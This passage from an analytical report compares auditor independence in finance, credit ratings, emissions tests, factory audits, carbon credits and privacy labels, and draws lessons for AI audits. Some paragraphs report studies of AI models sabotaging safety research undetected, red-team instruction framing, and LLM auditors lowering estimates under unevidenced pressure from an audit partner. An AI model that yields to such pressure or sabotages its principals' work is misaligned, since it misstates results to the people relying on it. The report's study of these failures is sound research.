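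The difference is modest, but the manipulation was weak, since nobody had a real client or stood to gain anything. The participants also had reasons to be careful. They had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The cases had no agreed answers, so the experiment shows that the role influenced the auditors' judgement, but it can't show how often they were wrong.

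The second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each side. Everyone received the same information. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value, and earned an extra $3 if it fell within $3 million of the benchmark, an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. Despite this incentive, sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents believed their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

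Some agents earned a flat fee, others shared in their client's gains, and others could receive extra money from the client afterwards. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates. But each combination of role and pay had only about nine agents, and their estimates varied widely. To produce a clear result, the gap between the two sides would have had to differ by about $8 million from one pay scheme to another, which is as large as the gap itself. The experiment shows that people can be biased without a financial stake, but it is weak evidence that pay makes no difference.

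In the third experiment, every agent received a flat $9. Sellers' agents still gave higher private estimates than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Whether agents got to know their client or never met them made no significant difference. The agents were also overconfident, since 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' but only 25% were right.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may simply have wanted to be consistent with their earlier advice, and that participants, unlike real auditors, faced no punishment for fraud. Other research on human auditors has mixed results. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, cites studies in which auditors became more lenient when they had an incentive to keep a client, and audit partners demanded smaller corrections when their pay depended on client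 retention. But in another study, auditors who felt intense pressure from a client proposed larger corrections. Strong competition for promotion has also made auditors stricter with an important client.

These findings are compatible with the large effect of incentives in Gujarat. Auditors there could find the right answer by taking a sample and having it tested, so a reward for accuracy gave them a reason to do the work. Agents in the laboratory had to weigh ambiguous information, and rewarding them for accuracy didn't make them aware of how biased they were. Better incentives are therefore more likely to help when auditors can measure the answer than when they have to judge it.

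### Backchecks for AI audits

AI audits involve both measurement and judgement. A second auditor with the same logs should get the same ratio of women's to men's pass rates in a hiring tool. But an assessor who has worked closely with a developer for months may unknowingly lean towards the developer's view when judging whether a frontier model's remaining risks are acceptable.

Proposals for AI audits often address the choice of auditor or the auditor's financial interests. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests giving early access to auditors the developer did not select. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the leading companies, and recommend that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the audited company. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that audit reports disclose how the auditors were paid.

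These ideas are sensible, but the Gujarat experiment doesn't show that any of them would work alone. Duflo and colleagues expected its four parts to depend on each other. Without backchecks, for example, a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor, and if plants chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients even with backchecks. The laboratory results also suggest that an auditor without shares may still be biased.

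Backchecks may be the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, auditors and backcheckers used the same equipment and procedures to measure the same pollutants, but AI testers often have no common method. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. They gave one automated attacker 45 versions of the instructions, adapted from five real exercises, and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. Two honest testers could therefore reach different results on the same model just because their instructions differed.

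Noise of this kind makes dishonesty harder to detect. Suppose the difference between two honest runs of a fairness test has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and a dishonest auditor shifts every result 5 points in the client's favor. A single backcheck can't distinguish that shift from chance. Over 16 backchecked audits, the standard error of the average difference falls to 1.25 points, and the bias becomes obvious. A pollution auditor who measures eight pollutants for several clients quickly builds up such a record, but an assessor who examines two or three frontier models a year does not. A regulator could reduce the noise by requiring both parties to test the same frozen version of the model with the same prompts and scoring rules, but then a backcheck would repeat any flaws in the test.

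Auditors can't check for some harms by repeating a measurement. An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so nobody can directly check whether the hiring tool was right to reject her. A claim that a model won't sabotage its owner's work is even harder to check, because if no sabotage has been observed, that may mean only that the model has had no opportunity or that nobody noticed.

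An alternative is to plant a flaw and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version in which an inspector's employer randomly alters the thing under inspection. For AI, a regulator could ask a developer to insert a known defect into some of the versions it sends to auditors. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) describes tests in which the researchers knew the right answers and gave them to the auditors afterwards. The researchers say this may be impossible in real use. Planted flaws would at least expose an auditor who did no work. They would be a weaker test of whether an auditor can find unfamiliar problems, and a developer that knew about the defect could warn the auditor.

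### Experiments on AI assessors

Apparently no experiment published since 2024 has varied how human assessors of AI systems are paid or who chooses them. The sabotage study did not pay its 25 auditors for successful detection and did not compare different forms of pay.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on auditors' honesty, using a computer simulation. In one version, the evaluator earns fees from AI developers, who can submit several attempts and get early access to new tests. Market concentration rose in 30 pairs of runs with rule-based actors and fell in two pairs where language models made the decisions. Neither result was statistically established, and neither measures whether an evaluator told the truth.

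There is more evidence on AI models as auditors, which could matter if assessors hand more of their work to them. Wang had nine models estimate items in a fictional company's accounts, such as its reserve for unpaid bills. In 371 trials, a model's first estimate matched the evidence, but the client's finance chief called it too high without offering new evidence. A lower figure would have increased the company's reported profit. The models gave way in only two of these trials. When the finance chief also hinted at a job for the human auditor, the models usually referred the matter to a senior colleague.

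Pressure from inside the audit firm was more effective on some models. When the partner in charge asked for a lower figure, again without evidence, Gemma 4 31B complied in all 38 trials and Qwen3.8 27B in 43 of 48, while the six OpenAI and Anthropic models rarely did. This could matter when clients pay for their own audits, because a partner who wants to keep a client can pass on the client's wishes as an internal instruction. But the pressure in these trials was mild, and the models were auditing financial accounts rather than other AI systems.

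## What the records of older auditing industries show

The researchers in Gujarat could compare each audit with a second measurement of the same chimney. Most evidence on paid auditors comes instead from the inspection files, bond ratings and test results that industries produce routinely. These records cover far more audits than any experiment has, but nobody assigned the auditors at random, and usually nobody repeated the measurement. Each study therefore needs another way to judge whether the audits were accurate, and how far to trust its result depends largely on that method.

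### Financial audits in the United States

Companies listed on US stock exchanges hire and pay the firms that audit their accounts. Until 2002 the audit profession policed itself through peer review. After Enron and other scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years.

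Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the latest results. Inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms and found a serious deficiency in 23% of them, down from 38% a year earlier. The rates vary widely between groups of firms:

| Auditors | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
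| US firms outside the global networks, more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Firm size doesn't fully explain the differences in audit quality. Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports fault rates of 5% for Deloitte and EY but 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, though all four are among the six largest firms. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they reviewed, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

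None of these figures is a false-pass rate. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that a deficiency of this kind means the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion when it signed the report. The accounts may still be right. In one case, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the prices that a consumer-goods company used to record revenue in some of its business units. An AI assessor who declares a model safe after trying 20 prompts would similarly lack sufficient evidence, even if the model is safe.

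Inspectors see only the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, so they often can't tell whether the accounts were false. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from the audit industry's own association, counts one restatement of accounts among 312 audits reviewed in 2025. Those audits seem to be from the six largest firms, which had a combined deficiency rate of 13%. If so, about 40 of the audits rested on too little evidence, and one led to a correction. The industry can fairly argue from this that a deficiency rarely means false accounts, but inspectors who can't examine a company's books will miss some false accounts.

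A second problem is that most of the sample was not random. Inspectors chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits because they looked risky and 12 at random, and a team working on special topics picked the other four. All three deficient audits came from the risky group, so the firm's overall rate is probably lower than the published 5%. The 12 random audits are too few to confirm this. Even if a fifth of all Deloitte's audits were deficient, a random sample of 12 would include none of the deficient ones about 7% of the time.

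### Better audits or milder inspectors

A deficiency rate depends on the inspectors' strictness as well as the auditors' work. The Big Four's rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% and then 8%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Changes in the quality of the work alone are unlikely to explain such large swings in five years.

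George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office, questions the latest fall in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% over three rounds of inspections. Kramer puts the odds that the last drop happened by chance at 1 in 6,000, and notes that the earlier trend would have left the Big Four as a whole at 14% to 17%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms see draft reports and can ask the board to remove findings, and the law keeps those exchanges secret. The four firms' reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. Kramer suspects that the board dropped some findings at the firms' request, but concedes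 that this is speculation.

The results for other firms fit this theory only partly. Deficiencies also fell steeply at small US firms, which have much less political influence than the Big Four. This suggests that either audits improved generally or the regulator became milder with everyone. Outside the US, the rate rose slightly at members of the global networks but fell at other firms. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that audit regulators surveyed in 52 jurisdictions had findings on 35% of inspected audits in 2025, up from 26% in 2022. Jha quotes the PCAOB's chairman as saying that the board was still working to identify what had produced its results. Until it does, the fall from 38% to 23% is weak evidence that audits improved.

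### Whether inspection improved audits

Studies of the PCAOB's earlier years avoid some of this difficulty by looking at what happened after inspections. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured how strongly share prices reacted when companies announced their earnings:

abnormal return over three days = a + b × earnings surprise

An earnings surprise is the gap between a company's actual earnings and the median analyst's forecast. If investors trust reported earnings more, the same surprise should move the share price further. The PCAOB began inspecting different auditors at different times, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditors were already under inspection with companies whose auditors were not. They found that inspection increased the price response to a given surprise by almost 20%, so a surprise that used to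 move a share price by 2% would move it by about 2.4%.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, also changed many other things, and companies may have become more careful after Enron without any new law. But the effect was even stronger among companies exempt from the law's requirement for an audit of financial controls. Former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had the most reason to reassure investors, but the effect was not concentrated among them. It also appeared among small auditors, whose first inspections the PCAOB spread over three years. The study shows that investors trusted audited accounts more, but the accounts may not have become more accurate. Two of the study's three authors had held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB, although the board did not fund the work.

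DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, examine auditors' conduct more directly. US auditors must also give an opinion on a company's internal controls, the procedures that keep errors out of its accounts. These opinions had been too lenient. DeFond and Lennox cite a study by Rice and Weber which found that only 32% of companies that later restated their accounts had disclosed a related weakness at the time. That figure is a share of companies known to have had errors, so it leaves out those whose errors never came to light.

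From 2010, inspectors concentrated on audits of controls. The more of these audits they criticised at an audit firm, the more adverse opinions the firm went on to issue. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% at firms with few criticisms (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% at firms with many (the 90th). The extra adverse opinions tended to go to companies whose accounts did turn out to contain misstatements, which suggests that auditors had not simply become harsher with everyone to placate the inspectors. Fees also rose at the larger audit firms, as one would expect if they were doing more work.

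Auditors may also work harder only on the audits they expect someone to check. Large audit firms run inspections of their own, and *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* finds that staff can often predict which audits the firm will pick. They put extra effort into those audits, then return to their old level after a good rating but keep working harder for that client after a bad one. The backchecks in Gujarat avoided this problem because auditors didn't know which readings the colleges would repeat. A regulator that announces which AI model it will re-examine should expect to get a careful audit of that model and to learn little about the others.

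The usual signs of a good audit can mislead. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia compared several of them with the PCAOB's inspection findings. Many did predict deficiencies, but auditors who warned that a client might not survive, which researchers often treat as a sign of rigour, were more likely to have done deficient work. Some of them may have used the warning as a disclaimer.

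### Credit ratings

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default, and since the 1970s the borrowers have mostly paid them. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools many debts and divides the income into slices, with the safest slice paid first. An agency uses a model to calculate how large the safest slice can be and still qualify for the top rating, AAA, and the CDO's creator can earn more when that slice is larger.

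A leading credit rating agency often allowed collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) a larger AAA slice than its own model supported. These upward adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the worst model results, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments were later downgraded most severely. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default-risk standard for AA, one grade lower.

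Almost every CDO did badly in the financial crisis, so later losses alone are poor evidence of inflated ratings. Griffin and Tang's comparison with the agency's own model is more convincing because it doesn't depend on hindsight. If analysts had good reasons to depart from the model, the CDOs with large adjustments should not have done worse than the others, but they did. The study doesn't show whether the analysts wanted to please clients or had persuaded themselves that the deals were sound.

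It also can't show that payment by issuers was to blame, since issuers paid for all of these ratings. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found a better comparison in the 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers a few years before Standard & Poor's (S&P), which switched in 1974. While investors still paid S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After the switch, the difference disappeared because S&P's ratings rose, but only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those expected to bring in higher fees. The study has no measure of which ratings were right, so S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, though it is hard to see why an honest correction would favour the more lucrative clients.

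Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency that investors pay. Rapid Ratings was quicker to downgrade companies that later defaulted, but its ratings also changed more often. Part of this difference may arise because Rapid Ratings uses a statistical model, while Moody's relies on analysts and committees. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones began to cover it. A second rating that the client doesn't control may therefore improve the first, even if the client still pays for the first.

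### Vehicle emissions tests

In New York State, private garages test cars for emissions, and drivers can choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. The state limited what garages could charge, so they couldn't compete much on price, and an easy pass was one of the few other ways to attract customers.

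Nobody retested the cars, so leniency is inferred from pass rates, and the number of dirty cars that passed is unknown. The study supports the theoretical prediction that honest auditors lose business when clients can shop around. It also fits an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (Pierce and Snyder, 2008), which followed inspectors who worked at several garages and found that their pass rates shifted towards each garage's norm. Auditors in Gujarat also reported differently under different rules.

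Fabricated results can leave traces even when nobody repeats the test. In Mexico City, a dishonest testing centre could measure the emissions of a clean "donor" car and record the result under a dirty car's number plate, so two consecutive tests of supposedly different cars looked suspiciously alike. Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, used this pattern to estimate that roughly one in ten owners of old cars had paid for a false result. A regulator could look for similar traces in AI audits, such as identical error patterns in tests of different models, but it would need the raw logs from many audits rather than just the final reports.

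### Factory labour audits

Clothing and electronics brands use private auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, unpaid overtime and unsafe buildings. Either the brand or the factory pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid, when one of them had visited the factory before, and when their team was all male or had less training or experience.

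Only reported violations were counted, and the true number is unknown. Factories that pay for their own audits might have better conditions to begin with, and a factory may have fixed some problems between two visits by the same auditor. Differences in factory conditions are a less plausible explanation for the training result, because better-trained auditors would have to be visiting worse factories. It seems more likely that they notice more violations.

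The result on repeat visits is perhaps the most awkward for AI audits, because assessors need time inside a developer to understand its complicated systems. That need is a large part of the case for embedded evaluation. But if familiarity also makes assessors report less, a developer would do well to keep the same auditing organisation and change the individual assessors.

### Carbon credits

A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project kept out of the atmosphere. The project's developer hires and pays a verifier, who checks the claim against a published method. The number of credits comes from a subtraction:

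credits = emissions expected without the project − emissions with it

Suppose a developer claims that a forest would lose 1,000 hectares without protection, and it loses only 200. The developer can sell credits for 800 hectares. If similar unprotected forests lost only 300, the project saved 100, and seven-eighths of the credits are for forest it didn't save. The verifier could have measured the 200 hectares perfectly and followed every rule, because the error is in the developer's prediction of 1,000.

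In *Action Needed to Make Carbon Offsets from Forest Conservation Work for Climate Change Mitigation*, West and colleagues (2023) compared each of 26 forest projects in six countries with an area built from similar unprotected forest. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and only about 6% of the expected credits in the study matched real reductions. Verra, which certified the projects, disputed the choice of comparison areas.

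*Systematic Assessment of the Achieved Emission Reductions of Carbon Crediting Projects* (Probst and colleagues, 2024) gives the broadest estimate. It combined studies of 2,346 projects that had received almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all credits issued at the time. Less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions. The share was 25% for forest protection, well above the estimate by West and colleagues, so the numbers depend a good deal on the projects and methods chosen. For cleaner cooking stoves it was 11%. Crediting wind farms in China had no detectable effect on emissions, probably because investors would have built them anyway.

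Projects that destroyed HFC-23, an industrial waste gas, did best, at 68%, partly because a factory can meter the gas it destroys and would have little reason to destroy it without credits. But projects that destroyed SF6, another waste gas, reached only 16%, so metering isn't enough. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia*, found that plants produced more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it.

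These figures measure the whole system of methods, developers and verifiers, not how often a verifier passed a project that broke the rules. If the rules themselves allowed inflated baselines, stricter verifiers would not have prevented most of the failures. An AI developer's claim that its safeguards prevented 90% of misuse depends on the same kind of baseline, since someone has to estimate how much misuse there would have been without the safeguards.

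### Where the studies disagree

Researchers disagree most about whether competition makes auditors lenient. The emissions tests suggest that it does, and *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reached a similar conclusion about bonds. As the agency Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no such effect after allowing for differences between industries that influenced Fitch's share. In insurance, *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) found that S&P entered with stricter standards than the established agency, and strong insurers sought its rating to stand out. Competition may therefore help when good firms want to prove that they are better,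 but do harm when most clients just need to pass, as in emissions testing. A compulsory AI audit with a pass mark looks more like the second case.

It is also disputed whether long relationships with clients make auditors less reliable. Factory auditors report fewer problems at factories they have audited before. But Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that accounting fraud was more common in an audit firm's first three years with a client, and found no increase after long relationships. Both results could be right, because a new audit firm has to learn the client's business, while an individual auditor who returns to a factory may have made friends there.

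The failure rates in these industries probably overstate how often audits fail in general, because researchers tend to study industries that have had scandals. Congress set up the PCAOB because of Enron, and the financial crisis prompted much of the research on credit ratings. Few economists study the certification of lifts or electrical plugs, which rarely makes the news. Averaging these rates and applying the result to AI audits would therefore be a mistake. Comparisons within an industry, such as between audits paid for by factories and audits paid for by brands, are less affected by this bias because both groups come from the same industry.

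| Industry | Who pays the assessor | Whether anyone rechecks | How researchers measured error | What changed reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | The audited company | The PCAOB reviews parts of selected audits | Missing evidence in audit files, later restatements, share-price reactions | Public inspection, with better evidence for its early years than for the latest fall in deficiencies |
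| Credit ratings | Mostly the issuer; investors at some agencies | No routine recheck, though defaults eventually reveal some errors | The agency's own model, rival ratings, later downgrades and defaults | Payment by issuers raised ratings; an investor-paid rival made them more informative; results on competition conflict |
| Vehicle emissions tests | The driver | No retest in the New York data | Pass rates in New York; suspiciously similar readings in Mexico City | More local competitors went with higher pass rates |
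| Factory labour audits | The brand or the factory | No independent recheck in the data | Number of violations reported | Payment by the factory and returning auditors went with fewer reported violations; training went with more |
| Carbon credits | The project developer | Registries review paperwork; researchers later compared results with similar places | Estimated reductions against credits issued | The type of project and its baseline; little evidence on verifiers themselves |

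## What happened with self-certification and trust seals in other fields

Auditors of factories and carbon projects at least examine something themselves, but many certificates are based only on a company's description of its own practices. The company signs a declaration and may pay a fee to display a seal. Researchers have studied such arrangements for websites, mobile apps and chemical plants, comparing the declarations with what the companies did.

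### Website privacy seals

In the early 2000s, a website that wanted to reassure visitors could put a privacy seal on its registration and checkout pages. TRUSTe issued the best-known seal and charged up to $7,999 a year for it. Applicants certified their own practices, and TRUSTe relied mainly on those statements and on user complaints. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

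Edelman tested the seals on about half a million of the web's most popular sites. He measured the sites' trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived there. It also installed the sites' programs on separate virtual computers, scanned for spyware, and checked the sites for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

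| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and its type of web address, such as .com or .org. Sites with forms and downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, and their owners may also be keener to get a seal, so he repeated the comparison among those sites alone. The difference was smaller but still statistically significant.

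Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. This is a conflict of interest, since a company that rates websites benefits if people distrust a rival's seal. But anyone could have repeated the main tests by signing up with a new email address and counting the messages it received.

A bigger problem is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe applied different standards, so the 5.4% isn't a false-pass rate. TRUSTe didn't limit how many emails a site could send or what its software could do. One address submitted to Maxmoolah.com, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, received 485 emails in a week, and the site may still have met TRUSTe's rules. Edelman argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. If so, the seal misled them even where TRUSTe had applied its rules correctly.

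TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study. It described SiteAdvisor as a potentially useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy, and said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. These figures suggest that the review had some substance, but they don't show whether TRUSTe turned away the right 12%. TRUSTe also said that, of four certified sites Edelman had singled out, two had left the programme, one had been listed as a member by mistake, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the two departed sites had held the seal for at least 8 and 13 months, and that their practices had been bad throughout.

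The Gratis Internet case is more damaging because it involves TRUSTe's own standard. The company sold the personal details of 7.2 million users although its privacy policy promised not to. According to Edelman, TRUSTe investigated Gratis in 2004 after complaints and cleared it. TRUSTe replied that it later expelled Gratis publicly, before New York's attorney general sued the company. Both accounts may be true. Carolyn Hodge, writing for TRUSTe, acknowledged in a comment below the reply that some companies were no longer in the programme because Edelman had pointed them out.

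Edelman also found that TRUSTe's members became less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 two years later and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. This fits his account of a seal that relies on its early members' reputation. However, he judged past members by their recent behaviour. The early figures might therefore leave out dishonest sites that had since shut down, so the true rise could be smaller.

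### The stricter seal and the skipped reviews

BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau (BBB), also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, but it required them to belong to a local BBB branch, have a satisfactory complaints record and follow about three dozen rules. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. With numbers this small, a result this good would occur about 7% of the time even if BBBOnLine's members were no better than other sites. The evidence that it avoided TRUSTe's problem is therefore good, but the evidence that its members were better than average is weaker.

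Few companies wanted BBBOnLine's stricter seal, or few could get it. BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates in total, had a backlog of applications, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants. The BBB's "reliability" seal, which involved less scrutiny, had about 50,000 members, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy. Careful certification is slow, and most firms had little reason to wait for it when an easier seal was available.

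In November 2014, the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe, which it alleged had skipped more than 1,000 of its advertised annual recertifications between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each skipped review. The final order, approved in March 2015, bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, and each later violation could cost it up to $16,000 (FTC, 2015). The legal news site JD Supra noted that the FTC announced no action against companies that had kept displaying the seal without being rechecked.

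The TRUSTe case shows that a certifier can neglect its main promise for about seven years before anyone stops it, under a regulator that had endorsed seals as a substitute for its own rules. It doesn't show how many of the companies whose reviews TRUSTe skipped had broken the rules.

### Privacy labels on apps

App stores publish privacy labels without using a certifier. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to state which data their apps collect and why, and it displays the answers as a short label. Google introduced a similar "Data Safety" section in 2022. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that Apple says it has not verified the labels.

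To check a label, researchers run the app and compare the data it sends with what the developer declared. Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, and Xiao and colleagues did this with iPhone apps. Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024), in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, did it with Android apps. Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026), in *AVP-Inspect*, tested apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. They built a device that imitates a Bluetooth mouse and keyboard and used it to explore each app for up to 20 minutes.

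| Study | Apps tested | What counted as an error | Share of tested apps with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | 1,687 iPhone apps | Sending data that the developer had not declared | 16% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 iPhone apps | Undeclared data, or missing or wrong purposes | 67% |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Almost 5,000 Android apps | Accessing or sharing undeclared data | 81% |
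| Xiong and colleagues | 324 Vision Pro apps | A mismatch with the label, the privacy policy or a file for Apple's reviewers | 58% |

The figure for Koch and colleagues comes from a later review in *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023). Koch and colleagues opened each app without tapping through its screens, so they would have missed data that an app sends only during use. This helps explain why their figure is much lower than the others, but the studies also counted different things. Xiao and colleagues drew their sample from apps that used sensitive functions or whose labels conflicted with their privacy policies, so 67% is probably too high for iPhone apps in general. They also counted a label as wrong if it declared the data but omitted one of the purposes. Arkalakis and colleagues included cases that Google's rules may exempt, such as data that a company processes only briefly, or shares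 after the user agrees. The sample behind the 58% for Vision Pro apps includes 77 apps that sent no data. Among the rest, 76% had at least one violation.

The definition of an error can change the reported error rate, even within one small sample. The Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 Android apps with their privacy policies. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* reports that Mozilla found almost 80% inconsistent, while Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026), in *PrivPRISM*, give the figure as nearly 40%. The lower figure may cover only the more serious discrepancies. A regulator that wanted to publish an error rate for AI self-assessments would also have to decide which discrepancies to count.

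Comparing a privacy label with the developer's own privacy policy takes less work because nobody has to run the app. Silva and colleagues found discrepancies between the two in nearly 53% of 7,770 popular Android games and 61% of 1,711 other apps. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) examined iPhone apps labelled as collecting no data and found that 97% had policies describing some data collection. But a policy isn't a reliable record of what an app does either. About 65% of the Android games shared a policy with other apps, so a sentence about location data may refer to a different app.

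*The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) compared the labels of about 100,000 apps listed in both Apple's and Google's app stores. For 22% of them, the two labels differed on whether the app collected data. The Google label for KineMaster, a video editor, declared no data collection, while its Apple label declared that it collected location data and identifiers. The two versions of an app can differ, but in many of these cases one of the labels must be wrong.

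### Mistakes and deception

Many of the errors look like honest mistakes. Developers build apps partly from other companies' code, for example to show advertisements or count users, and often don't know what data that code collects. In the study by Arkalakis and colleagues, 59% of discrepancies came from this kind of code. Developers who read the supplier's instructions may still get the label wrong. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 suppliers' guides to filling in Apple's label and found that 9 were incorrect, 4 incomplete and 1 vague. Flurry's analytics code collected precise locations from 76 apps, but Flurry didn't tell developers in its guide to declare location data.

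Some developers also over-report the data their apps collect, which a dishonest developer would have no reason to do. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) checked 20 apps and found that Signal, a messaging app known for its privacy, had under-reported while Instagram had over-reported. *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, by Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, found both kinds of error among 1.1 million Android apps. For *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022) watched 12 iPhone developers fill in labels for their own apps. Lorrie Cranor, one of the researchers, wrote in Communications of the ACM that even developers who tried to be accurate had trouble.

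Confusion can't explain all the errors. The other 41% of discrepancies in the Android study came from the developers' own code. Some of the apps with incomplete labels asked users for consent, and 79% of those ignored the answer. The errors also tend to favour the developer. In a study of 2,047 apps, *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) found that developers more often disclosed something in the policy but left it out of the label than the reverse. This may happen because legal staff write the policy while programmers fill in the label, but the omissions also shorten the label, which is what most users see.

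Xiong and colleagues found contact details for 119 of the 188 developers whose apps had violations and asked them about the problems. Ten replied. Two agreed to refine their disclosures, five said their labels already covered the data, and four said they had relied on a supplier's documentation (some gave more than one answer). One argued that "usage data" covered a device identifier, which Apple's rules require developers to declare separately. Apple reproduced the findings. The developers who replied were probably among the more conscientious, so their answers can't show how common deception is.

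Developers may also get labels wrong because they don't look very hard, which is neither lying nor an honest mistake. Checking what data a supplier's code sends takes work and will probably make the label less attractive. A vendor that builds a hiring tool on another company's AI model is in much the same position. Fines would deter liars and give careless vendors a reason to test the model before declaring anything about it. Better instructions would help only vendors who were already trying to make accurate declarations.

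### Responsible Care

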